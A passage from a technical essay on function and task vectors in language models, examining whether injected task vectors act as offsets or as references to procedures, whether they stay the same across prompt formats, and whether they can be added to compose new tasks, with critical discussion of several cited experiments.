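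The vector also favours "Johannes" for South Africa and "Aleppo" for Syria, so it seems to encode something closer to "a city in this country" than to "the capital".

### Injecting the vector too late

Function vectors work best in early and middle layers and stop working about two-thirds of the way up. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy drops sharply after layer 48 of 80. Todd and colleagues argue that an offset would work equally well from any layer, because the residual stream would carry it to the output. They conclude that the vector acts through nonlinear computation in the middle layers.

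This is probably right, but late injection could also fail because distant layers may use different directions for the same information. Todd and colleagues claim only that nearby layers share a common space. A direction that means "plural" in layer 9 of GPT-J could mean nothing in layer 25, so even a genuine offset might not work there.

Timing is another possible reason. In the prompt "Q: France, A:", attention heads have to copy information about France to the final colon, and what they copy may depend on the task. Suppose the model has gathered several facts at the token "France" by layer 12, including the country's capital and language. A vector for the country-to-capital task, injected at the colon in layer 9, could then make the heads copy "Paris". Injecting it at layer 25 would be too late, because the heads would already have copied something else.

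On this view, the vector selects a result that the model has already computed at the query word, rather than making the model work out the capital. This would still be a kind of reference, because attention has to respond to the vector, but it would refer to a stored result and not to a procedure. One could test this by injecting the vector as usual while letting the final token attend only to an early-layer state of "France", from before the model has gathered facts about the country. If the model still answered "Paris", the layers above the injection must have computed the capital.

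GPT-J's behaviour in ordinary sentences also suggests that the vector calls up the task rather than performing it. Given "A couple years ago I visited Belarus, and" with the capital vector added, the model continued "I was in Minsk". When this sentence was tested with various countries, the right capital appeared within ten tokens 56.7% of the time, compared with 3.9% without the vector. An offset that turned the country into its capital would be expected to produce "Minsk" immediately after "and", but the capital appeared later, where it fitted the grammar. The experimenters added the vector again at every new token, so GPT-J didn't have to retain it, but the later layers still had to combine it with the context of the sentence.

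### Relations that do behave like offsets

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) makes the case for simple arithmetic, based on models with 124 million to 176 billion weights. When a prompt asks for the capital of Poland, the logit lens at the last token ranks "Poland" highest for some layers, then "Warsaw". The paper traces this switch to MLPs in the later layers, which add a vector to the residual stream.

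If that vector is a general "capital of" step, the vector that turns Poland into Warsaw should also turn China into Beijing. Merullo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium by reusing late MLP outputs on other words. They conclude that language models sometimes use simple vector arithmetic for relations like this one, so a reusable offset seems to exist for some relations but not all.

These MLP outputs have little or no effect in early layers, whereas function vectors have little or none in late ones. The two results concern different vectors from different parts of the model, so they don't conflict. Both accounts could be true of the same answer. A function vector in the middle layers might call up the "capital of" procedure, and the last step of that procedure might be a late MLP that adds an offset. One could check this by injecting the function vector for capitals and seeing whether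 the late MLPs then produce the vectors that Merullo and colleagues found.

Offsets also exist in the hidden states of larger models, though other information partly obscures them. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, recorded Llama 2 7B's states for countries and capitals after "She travelled to". They then added a difference such as Athens − Greece to another country's state and looked for the nearest capital. With the raw states, the nearest capital was the correct one about 50% of the time at best.

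The raw states mix a word's meaning with unrelated facts, such as its spelling, so Feucht and colleagues transformed them with a matrix built from the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. Accuracy on capitals rose to about the level the model reaches when given examples in a prompt. For relations between written forms, such as "code" and "coding", they built the matrix from heads that copy text verbatim, and accuracy rose from about 30% to about 80%. They did not inject these offsets into the model, so the experiment shows that the model's states have this structure but not that the model uses it. They speculate that the late MLPs do use it, and that the vectors Merullo and colleagues found may be the same offsets.

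Merullo and colleagues found their effect only for one-to-one relations. An offset should work less well for other kinds. If adding the same $v$ to two athletes' vectors gave exactly "basketball" both times, the two vectors would have to be identical. As with cycles, a model only has to come close, so an offset could still work if the athletes' vectors were very similar. One relation that did work was "able" to "unable". Although these words are antonyms, the task always goes from the plain word to the one with "un-", so it forms no cycle and the proof doesn't apply.

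Capitals, plurals and past tenses also run in one direction, so a model could handle them with offsets, at least in the final step. Antonyms and the next day of the week require more than an offset. French translation is harder to classify because it also runs in one direction, but its function vector decodes mostly to nonsense. This suggests that the vector itself does little to supply the French word.

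### Working vectors and unreadable answers

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports that vectors can work even when the logit lens doesn't find the right answer at any layer. The single-author preprint, from April 2026, covers 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each task has eight differently worded prompts, and Nadaf transferred vectors from each wording to every other, which gives $8\times7\times12\times6 = 4{,}032$ pairs. Nadaf calls the vectors function vectors but doesn't select heads to build them. Each vector is the average residual stream after 15 correct examples minus the average after 15 incorrect ones.

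For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf counted the vector as working if its accuracy exceeded 10%, and the lens as working if it ranked the right token in its top ten more than 10% of the time at some layer.

| | Lens works | Lens fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Vector works** | 58 | 10 |
| **Vector fails** | 3 | 1 |

Some of the gaps are large. For capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a vector reached 88% accuracy, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%. The vectors also decoded to nonsense, even on tasks where they worked more than 90% of the time. Nadaf concludes that they encode instructions rather than answers.

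Todd and colleagues, by contrast, got plural nouns and past-tense verbs from their vectors. Nadaf's subtraction may explain the difference. If the correct and incorrect examples contain similar answer words, subtracting one average from the other removes what those words contribute.

The main lens readings come from runs without the vector, so the comparison with the lens is less striking than it sounds. Base Llama gave the right capital in only 8% of those runs, so it isn't surprising that the capital rarely showed up in the lens readings.

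Nadaf also applied the lens after injecting the vector, which is a fairer test. For capitals in base Llama, the answer was still among the lens's ten likeliest tokens at most 7.8% of the time. But at the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so the model can't usually have been giving the right capital as its next word. Its output could still be scored as correct, because Nadaf accepted the answer anywhere in the next five tokens. "The city of Paris" would count, for example, even though its first token isn't "Paris". Much of the gap could therefore come from the scoring. The result for the first-letter task, which has the largest gap (96% against 4.7%), is especially doubtful, because a single letter is likely to turn up in almost any few words.

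In Mistral, by contrast, injection raised the rate at which the lens found the colours of objects from 1.2% to as much as 91.8%. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral write information about the answer directly into the residual stream, while those in Llama and Gemma change what attention heads or MLPs do. But the models may differ only in how early the answer becomes readable. In all six models, the vector tended to work better on tasks where injection improved the lens readings more (correlations of 0.61 to 0.88), which is hard to reconcile with an entirely separate mechanism in Llama and Gemma.

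The timing is better evidence for the reference account. In Llama, vectors worked best when Nadaf injected them in layers 2 to 8, but the lens detected answers only in layers 28 to 32. We would expect this delay if the layers in between did most of the computation. However, the lens may explain part of the delay, because it can miss information that early layers hold in a different form.

Nadaf also found that vectors worked best on tasks that the model could already partly do (correlations of 0.73 to 0.87), and takes this to mean that they redirect existing abilities. That seems plausible, but every prompt named the task, as in "The capital of France is", so the model had an instruction even without the vector. The vector may have contributed little more than a cue to answer briefly.

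### A small reference to a large procedure

Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to the references a computer program uses to call its own functions. If they are right, the antonym vector may be compact while the knowledge that "dynamic" is the opposite of "static" is spread over many layers. Finding the vector helps explain how the model represents which task to do, but explaining how the model does the task would require tracing what the later layers do once the vector is there.

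This also makes failed injections ambiguous. If a task's vector doesn't work, it may identify the model's procedure poorly, or the model may have no procedure for that task. A model that does well with examples in the prompt but badly with the vector could also be using the examples in a way that one vector can't trigger.

The reference account also gives less reason to expect vectors to combine. Offsets add, since applying $u$ and then $v$ to a word gives $w + u + v$. If $u$ and $v$ are references, the later layers may respond to their sum by running both procedures, only one, or neither. The sum also can't specify which procedure comes first, because $u+v = v+u$. For the query "big", taking the opposite and then the first letter gives "s". In the other order, the model would have to find the opposite of the letter "b".

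## Does each task have one vector, and each vector one task?

A program can call one function by several names, and a programmer who uses the wrong name can call the wrong function. If function vectors work as references, both things could happen in a language model. Antonym prompts in two formats might produce different vectors that both make the model give opposites. A vector from antonym prompts might also make the model do a different task that gives the same answers on the test words. A reusable unit should stay the same when only the wording changes, and it should encode the task it is named after.

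### One concept in three formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* compared vectors for seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses, and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats, which were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. For antonyms, an open-ended prompt pairs "resistant" with "susceptible", while a multiple-choice prompt gives "unveil" and lists four words, and the correct answer is the letter next to "conceal". The researchers ran 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of concept and format through two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion weights.

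Like Todd and colleagues, the Amsterdam group chose function-vector heads by AIE, but they averaged the scores over all three formats instead of using only one. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by type of question rather than by concept. Vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered all seven concepts. But an antonym vector from open-ended prompts was nearly orthogonal to one from multiple-choice prompts.

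Naming a letter could be considered a different task from producing a word, so the group tried multiple-choice prompts that call for the word itself. The vectors still grouped by format. The group also looked at only the three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format. Within multiple-choice prompts, these heads' outputs grouped by concept, but the outputs for one concept were again nearly orthogonal between the two types of question. The group concludes that a function vector encodes something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", and that it contains no linear representation of "antonym" independent of format.

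That last step seems too strong. Suppose every vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a task part of length 1, and that all the different parts are at right angles to one another. Each vector then has a squared length of $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. Two vectors with the same format and different tasks share only the format part, and two vectors with the same task and different formats share only the task part, so their cosine similarities are

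$$\frac{3\times 3}{10} = 0.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1\times 1}{10} = 0.1.$$

These invented vectors reproduce the pattern in Llama quite well, even though their task part is identical in both formats. So near-orthogonality is good evidence that any common part is small, but it can't rule one out. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would show whether a common part remains.

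### Choosing heads for consistency

The Amsterdam group also searched directly for heads that represent a concept the same way in every format. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For one head, they compute the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They mark each pair 1 if the two prompts share a concept and 0 if they don't. The head's score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

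$$\text{score} = \rho(\text{similarities},\ \text{same-concept marks}).$$

Here is how that works for four prompts and two imaginary heads.

| Pair of prompts | Same concept? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Plural open, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Antonym open, plural open | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
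| Antonym open, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Head A's two highest similarities are for the two same-concept pairs, so its score is about 0.83. Head B's highest similarities are for the same-format pairs, and its score is exactly zero.

The group calls the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. Concept vectors group by concept across formats but keep some trace of the format, since vectors from the same type of question have an average similarity of 0.55. The heads that produce them are at about the same depth as function-vector heads, but in Llama 3.1 70B even the top-50 lists for the two kinds of head share only one head.

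Concept vectors should be more consistent than function vectors, because the group selected the attention heads used to build them for consistency. Whether these vectors affect the model's behavior is a more interesting question.

### Steering a prompt that shows two tasks

To test this, the group wrote prompts with three examples of one concept followed by two examples of English-to-French translation. Without intervention, the model tends to continue translating. The group then injected a vector for the first concept, taken from one of the three formats, and measured how the next-token probabilities changed. The table shows the results for the query "salty" in Llama 3.1 70B with antonym vectors. Before the injection, the model assigned 49% to the start of the French "salé" and 2% to "sweet".

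| Source of the vector | Biggest gains, function vector | Biggest gain, concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 points |

The function vector from French prompts produced "su" and "dou", the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which are French opposites of "salty". The function vector from multiple-choice prompts produced the bracket that comes before the letter of an answer. The concept vector promoted "sweet" every time.

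This is a single query, but the averages show the same pattern. Function vectors have the larger effect when the prompts they come from have the same format as the new prompt. They often lose it when the formats differ, especially if they come from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors usually have smaller effects that vary less with the source. With concept vectors, the prompt also still determines the output language. When the antonym examples were in Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model toward the Spanish opposite.

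However, concept vectors have very little effect on a zero-shot prompt. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already demonstrates, but they can't start one. This is a problem for the idea of a reusable unit, because the vectors that can start a task depend on the format, unlike concept vectors. There may be exceptions, because the RSA score is higher for heads that separate all seven concepts at once. A head that represents only antonyms consistently, and has a real effect on them, could have been missed.

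### Written instructions and examples

A bigger change to the prompt is to replace the examples with an instruction such as "Provide a word that is the semantic opposite". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt for 50 tasks, mainly in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

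Measuring the AIE requires spoiled prompts, but an instruction has no example outputs to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues instead replaced the instruction with a text of similar length and probability that doesn't help with the task: a string of sampled tokens, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. They had a larger model write the instructions and kept the five that worked best for each task.

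In the best models, the instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The instructions themselves reached 71 to 85% in the four main models, so the vectors capture much of their effect but not all.

The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven heads in common in the 3B models and four in the 8B models. Two random lists would share less than one head on average, so the overlap is real, but most of the heads differ. Restoring the top example heads had two to five times the effect of restoring the top instruction heads, apparently because the model spreads the information from an instruction over more heads. That could make any list of 20 somewhat arbitrary, but Davidson and colleagues got nearly the same instruction heads with short and long instructions and with all three kinds of spoiled prompt.

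Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from the instruction heads' outputs on example prompts, and from the example heads' outputs on instruction prompts. Both were always less accurate than vectors from matching heads and prompts, though the first kind usually lost less accuracy. They infer that instructions rely on heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples contribute less to following instructions. Consistent with this, example vectors already work in the base OLMo 2 models, while instruction vectors improve after instruction fine-tuning and again after training on human preferences.

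If the two vectors carry different information, using both should help. In three of the four main models, adding both at the same layer worked better than adding either alone. But Davidson and colleagues found that adding one vector twice worked about as well in some models. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the stronger intervention, though they leave open how much.

### Evidence for a common part

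Other experiments looked at different parts of the model and found much more in common between instructions and examples. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens to decode the output of individual heads, and found some whose outputs decode to words describing the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output of one head in layer 16 decodes to words like "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The second prompt doesn't contain the word "cities", so the head can't simply be copying it.

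They call these "lexical task heads" and report that, on average, instructions and examples share 73% of a task's heads. The criterion is lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten tokens describes the task on at least 10% of the prompts. Their more convincing evidence comes from an intervention in which they averaged the heads' outputs on one kind of prompt, scaled them up, and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from prompts about currencies had much less effect on the capitals task. Depending on the task, the intervention recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance.

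Yang and colleagues distinguish lexical task heads from function-vector heads, so their result doesn't contradict Davidson and colleagues. The two kinds of prompt could well share one part of the model's task representation and differ in another. The shared part may also vary in strength. Accuracy on antonyms differed by up to a factor of four between prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, and prompts that led to right answers tended to produce larger outputs from the lexical heads. Scaling up those outputs fixed some of the prompts that had failed.

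In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) used task vectors in three models that accept text and images. They took a vector from text examples such as "Greece: Athens" and injected it while the model processed a picture that stood for a country. In Idefics2, this gave 51% accuracy over six tasks, compared with 18% when the prompt contained the text examples and 43% when it contained image examples. Vectors from written instructions did about as well as vectors from five examples.

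In a two-dimensional plot, these vectors group by task, regardless of whether they come from text or images. This isn't directly comparable with the Amsterdam result, which appears to show the opposite. The text and image examples used the same "Q:" and "A:" template, and none of the prompts were multiple-choice. A whole hidden state also includes the output of every head and MLP up to that layer, including the lexical heads, so it is more likely to contain a shared part. Such plots are also designed to bring out groups, so two vectors in the same group don't necessarily point in nearly the same direction.

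Luo and colleagues also averaged the instruction vector with the vector from five examples, which improved accuracy by 18% over the example vector alone. Their explanation is that an instruction defines the task better, while examples define the form of the answer better. The result fits that explanation, but some of the improvement may come from noise cancelling out.

### A French vector that helps with Hindi

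A vector can also do more than its task label describes. For example, the vector for translating words into French sometimes made GPT-J continue in French after the translated word.

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, extracted vectors for English to French, English to German and English to Spanish in three small multilingual models. They then injected each vector into zero-shot prompts for 120 English words and checked what happened to the correct translation in ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Their measure is the change in the correct token's place in the model's ranking of next tokens:

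$$\Delta\text{rank} = \text{rank without the vector} - \text{rank with the vector}.$$

Averaged over the three vectors, $\Delta$rank was positive for every language. It was largest for Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, where the right token started lowest and had the most room to rise. For "password", the Italian "parola" gained the most in Gemma-2-2B, although none of the vectors came from Italian examples. The vectors for the different directions also use mostly the same heads. All the directions share eight of their top ten heads in Gemma, seven in Llama 3.2 3B and six in Tiny Aya.

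Removing the vector's direction from the residual stream reduced the number of correct translations, including in other languages, but changed accuracy on ordinary benchmarks by at most one or two points. The removal results give better evidence than the injections did that the model itself uses this direction when it translates.

Still, ranks are a weak measure. As Laiyk and colleagues point out, a token that moves from 10,000th place to 5,000th gets a large $\Delta$rank but still has no chance of being the answer. The French vector in GPT-J often produced the right French word, so a vector for one language must also carry something about that language. The French vector probably has a large part that means "translate" and a smaller part that selects French. Counting how often the model answers in each language with each vector would measure the smaller part.

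The Amsterdam experiments offer some support for this reading. In the larger models, vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. French was the only foreign language in the test prompts, so a general push toward "another language" would also make the French translation more likely.

### Month vectors that do the wrong task

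A translation vector that helps with ten languages still matches its label. But in an experiment posted on an online forum in August 2026, vectors had a different function from the one their label described, and the standard checks didn't reveal the mismatch.

Each task was to move a month forward by $k$ places. With $k=3$, the examples were pairs like "March, June" and "April, July", and the correct answer for "November" was "February". The experimenters extracted function vectors for all twelve values of $k$, from 0 to 11, in Llama-3.2-3B. They did this six times, with examples that used all twelve months or only some of them. The prompts always had the same number of examples, so a smaller set of months meant more repetition.

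Three checks gave good results. The model could do the tasks from the examples. Two vectors from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for the restricted sets, compared with 0.98 for the full set. Injecting vectors from the narrowest set raised zero-shot accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26.

Then the experimenters looked at what the model was answering. With vectors from September to December, it nearly always gave the month just before or just after the query, whatever $k$ was. They turned this into a score, the margin. For a query month $m$,

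$$\text{margin} = \text{share of answers equal to } m+k \;-\; \text{share of answers equal to } m\pm1.$$

The margin is the share of answers that are right minus the share that name a neighbour of the query month. If the task is to move forward five months and the query is "March", the right answer is "August" and the neighbours are "February" and "April". If 60% of the answers are right, 25% are neighbours and 15% are something else, the margin is 0.35. The experimenters averaged the margin over nine shifts, leaving out 0, 1 and 11, where the right answer is the query month itself or one of its neighbours.

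| Months in the examples | Different months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, weakest shift | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

With no vector, the model repeats the query, which is right only for a shift of 0, so its accuracy is 1/12, or 0.083. Vectors that worked for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 but failed on the other nine would score $3/12 = 0.25$, close to the 0.26 in the experiment. The average rose because of these three easy shifts, even though the vectors hardly ever worked for the rest.

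The similarity check could not have revealed this failure, because it compares a vector only with another copy of itself. The check on the model's own accuracy was misleading, because the model did better with examples from every restricted set than with examples from the full one. The injection settings did not cause the failure, since none of the 672 combinations of vector, layer and strength tested produced a positive margin. Unfamiliar queries did not cause it either, because every answer was a neighbour even on queries from September to December, the months used in the examples.

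They suggest that three different months are too few to pin down the task, so the vector instead encodes "next item" or "previous item", which are common in ordinary text. Ambiguous examples can have a similar effect. In one prompt from Yang and colleagues, "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile: " should give the maker, Dodge, but the second pair also fits "country of origin" and the model answers "America". There, the ambiguity led the model itself to a wrong answer, whereas in the month experiment the model still gave the right month from the same examples, even for months not among them. It must therefore have represented the value of $k$ in some form that the averaged outputs of the chosen heads did not capture.

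The twelve vectors from the full set are mostly alike. The experimenters attribute 80 to 95% of them to a common component, with a small correction for the size of the shift. If repetitive examples weaken that correction, or move it to other heads, the vector may encode little more than "give a nearby month".

It is too early to generalize from this result, which comes from one small model and one family of tasks and has not been peer-reviewed. The experimenters also chose the margin after seeing the outputs. They attribute the failures to the low number of different months, but all four sets that failed are also runs of consecutive months, which might favour neighbours. Examples limited to January, April, July and October would separate the two explanations. The experimenters couldn't repeat the comparison with task vectors, because those didn't work for the middle shifts even with all twelve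 months.

The checks are flawed regardless of how common the problem is, because average accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the intended task. Detecting this requires looking at the wrong answers, which would mean counting German and Spanish words for the French vector, and other cities in the right country, such as Johannesburg, for the capitals vector.

### Different vectors, same effect

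Todd and colleagues found that one vector kept most of its effect in 20 new templates, but they didn't compare it with the vectors that those templates would have produced. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the vectors from formats $A$ and $B$, their tests showed that $v_A$ often works in format $B$. This doesn't imply that $v_A$ and $v_B$ are equal or even similar, so the tests don't contradict the findings above.

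The invented vectors with a format part and a task part show how this could happen. In three dimensions, they could be

$$v_A = (3,0,1), \qquad v_B = (0,3,1).$$

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, but they have exactly the same effect on a later layer that responds only to the last entry. If other layers respond to the first two entries, each vector also adds some of its own format, like the bracket after "salty".

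The templates in those tests were also all variations on input-output pairs, so they differed less than open-ended and multiple-choice questions do. The Amsterdam group ran a test close to the one needed for that larger change. They took each head's average output on good prompts in one format and substituted it for the head's output on a spoiled prompt in another format. The table gives the largest rise in the right answer's probability from any single head in Llama 3.1 70B.

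| Output taken from | Inserted into | Biggest effect of one head |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, French | Open-ended, English | 0.41 |
| Multiple-choice | Open-ended, English | 0.23 |
| Open-ended, English | Open-ended, French | 0.22 |
| Multiple-choice | Open-ended, French | 0.12 |
| Open-ended, English | Multiple-choice | 0.02 |
| Open-ended, French | Multiple-choice | 0.01 |

A head's output on multiple-choice prompts can do a lot to restore an open-ended task, although the function vectors for the two formats are nearly orthogonal. Its output on open-ended prompts does almost nothing to restore a multiple-choice task. This may be because the answer to a multiple-choice question depends on the order of the options, and an open-ended prompt contains no information about how to handle a list. In all six cases, the five heads with the largest effects included some of the usual function-vector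 heads but none of the top concept-vector heads.

These results could mean that the vectors share a small common part that later layers can pick out, or that the model has learned to respond in the same way to several unrelated vectors. The second possibility would cause more trouble for attempts to add vectors. Researchers could isolate a common part and add that, but if the vectors only have the same effect, there is no reason to expect a rule that works for the antonym vector from one format to work for the antonym vector from another.

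## Can task vectors be added to make a new task?

Todd and colleagues tested addition on lists of words. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might copy the first country, copy the last one, or name the capital of either. They extracted function vectors for three of these tasks and combined them into a vector for the fourth:

$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}.$$

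The asterisk marks a composed vector, made by arithmetic instead of extraction. If the arithmetic works, injecting it into a prompt containing only the list should make the model answer "Paris". The three original tasks would give "France", "Rome" and "Italy", so "Paris" has to come from the combination.

One task can have different vectors in different formats, but that isn't a problem here because all the vectors come from prompts with the same template. The rule also has no coefficients to adjust for each new task.

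### When the sum would be exact

Suppose that each vector is the sum of a part $s$ for which item to select, a part $t$ for what to do with it, and a part $c$ that all four tasks share, such as the prompt format. Then

$$(c + s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{copy}}) + (c + s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{capital}}) - (c + s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{copy}}) = c + s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{capital}}.$$

"First" and "copy" cancel, leaving exactly the vector for Last-Capital. Without the subtraction, the sum would contain both selections, both transformations and two copies of $c$. The extra copy could badly distort the result, because this shared part can make up most of the vector, as it seemed to in the Amsterdam experiments.

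Selection and transformation may not separate so neatly. In that case, the composed vector misses the real one by

$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} - v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} = (v_{\text{Last-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Capital}}) - (v_{\text{Last-Copy}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}).$$

The first bracket is the step from "first" to "last" when the model names capitals, and the second is the corresponding step when it copies. If the two steps are equal, the sum is exact. Any difference between them is an interaction, which means the model represents "last" differently depending on whether it must copy the last item or name its capital.

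For example, let First-Copy be $(1,0)$, Last-Copy $(4,0)$ and First-Capital $(1,2)$. The composed vector for Last-Capital is $(4,0) + (1,2) - (1,0) = (4,2)$. If the real vector is $(3,2)$, the composed vector's first entry is 1 too large, because moving from first to last adds 3 to that entry for copying but only 2 for capitals.

Todd and colleagues measured accuracy, not the size of this gap. A small error could ruin the answer if it lies in a direction that later layers respond to, and a large error in another direction might have no effect. The composed vector also combines the random errors of three estimates. If those errors are independent and about equally large, their sum has three times the variance of the error in a single extracted vector, which makes a good score for the composed vector somewhat more impressive.

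### Eight tasks in three models

They ran the test with capitals and seven other transformations, five of which are in the table. "Extracted" is the function vector from prompts that demonstrate the full task, such as Last-Capital, and "composed" is the sum. The accuracies here, unlike those in their other experiments, include lists that the model gets wrong even with ten examples, so accuracy can be higher with a vector than with ten examples in the prompt.

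| Task on the last item | Model | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | GPT-J | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| English to French | GPT-J | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Present to past tense | GPT-J | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
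| | Llama 2 13B | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Antonym | GPT-J | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Product to company | GPT-J | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The composed vector's accuracy is hard to interpret without the extracted vector's, because an exact sum would reproduce the extracted vector, including its weaknesses. In Llama 2 70B, the composed vector for French scores 0.17 and the extracted vector only 0.13, even though the model translates the last word correctly 84% of the time when it has examples. Extraction failed here, so the result doesn't show whether the vectors add. The same is true of past tenses in the two smaller models.

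The clearest failure of addition itself is capitals in Llama 2 13B, where the extracted vector scores 0.73 and the composed one 0.37. This is hard to explain because the same sum works in both the smaller GPT-J and the larger Llama. The model's wrong answers might help explain it. If they were mostly "Rome", the sum failed to change which country was selected, and if they were mostly "France", the sum lost the conversion from country to capital. The published scores don't distinguish between these two errors.

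In GPT-J, the composed vector for capitals is four times as accurate as the extracted one and nearly twice as accurate as prompting with ten examples. This result is useful, but it is also evidence against exact addition, because an exact sum should have been only as accurate as the extracted vector. GPT-J may have trouble inferring Last-Capital from examples and so form a poor vector for it, while forming better vectors for the simpler tasks. It can evidently often find the last country's capital, so the examples must have specified the task badly. The composed vector may also have a stronger effect because it is longer, as when Davidson and colleagues added one vector twice.

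Llama 2 70B gives the best evidence for addition. The composed vector is at least as accurate as the extracted one on all eight tasks, and leads by at most 0.08. On average, the extracted vectors score 0.62 and the composed ones 0.65. The corresponding averages are 0.49 and 0.45 in Llama 2 13B, and 0.31 and 0.43 in GPT-J, but in these two models the composed vector is much better on some tasks and much worse on others. The comparison includes only one model of each size, and the models come from two families, so it would be premature to conclude that task vectors become more additive as models grow.

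### One step, reused eight times

Every one of the eight tests changes "first" to "last". Write $X$ for any of the transformations, and the rule becomes

$$v^*_{\text{Last-}X} = v_{\text{First-}X} + (v_{\text{Last-Copy}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}).$$

The bracket doesn't contain $X$, so each test adds the same vector to a different starting point. The Llama 2 70B results support the claim that one step, from the first item to the last, can be reused across eight transformations. This is a narrower result than eight successful compositions would suggest. None of the tests selects the third item or an item of a certain kind, and none combines two transformations.

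Todd and colleagues suggest that the sums may work because language tasks use separate mechanisms for selecting a word and transforming it. This seems plausible, because a vector could redirect attention to "France" without disturbing the mechanism that turns a country into its capital. Two transformations might interfere with each other more. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, a 2025 paper on chained tasks, includes, for instance, the task of naming the capital of the country that contains a given national park, where both steps transform the word.

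They report no control that injects one component alone. The First-Capital vector might mean little more than "name a capital", leaving the model to pick a country by default. If the default were the nearest one in the prompt, this vector alone would produce "Paris". This seems unlikely, because LLaMA 13B usually chose the first item of a list when Hendel and colleagues gave it no examples. But that was a different model with a different prompt format, and the control would be easy to run.

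A parallelogram between tasks differs from a parallelogram between words. Feucht and colleagues tested the word version on the tasks from the function-vector work by adding the difference between one input and its output to another input. It failed for many of the tasks. They find this unsurprising for many-to-one relations, such as a word's capitalized first letter, where many words share one answer, and for relations that may be too complex, such as the state a national park is in. Yet the composed vector for capitalizing the first letter of the last item scores 0.95 in GPT-J, above the 0.75 that the model reaches with examples. If a vector triggers a procedure, the vectors for procedures can form a parallelogram even when the words they act on do not.

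Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, found similar parallelograms among the weights of networks whose starting weights had been tuned for learning related functions quickly. Combining the weights for three functions gave working weights for a fourth. This worked perfectly in transformers on the simplest set of functions and less reliably on some others.

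### Mixing two tasks instead of composing them

Suppose a model receives the vectors for "give the opposite" and "translate into French" along with the query "big". If it composes the tasks, it answers "petit". But it might also mix them, answering "small" on some occasions and "grand" on others, and almost never "petit". The probability of an answer $y$ would then be roughly

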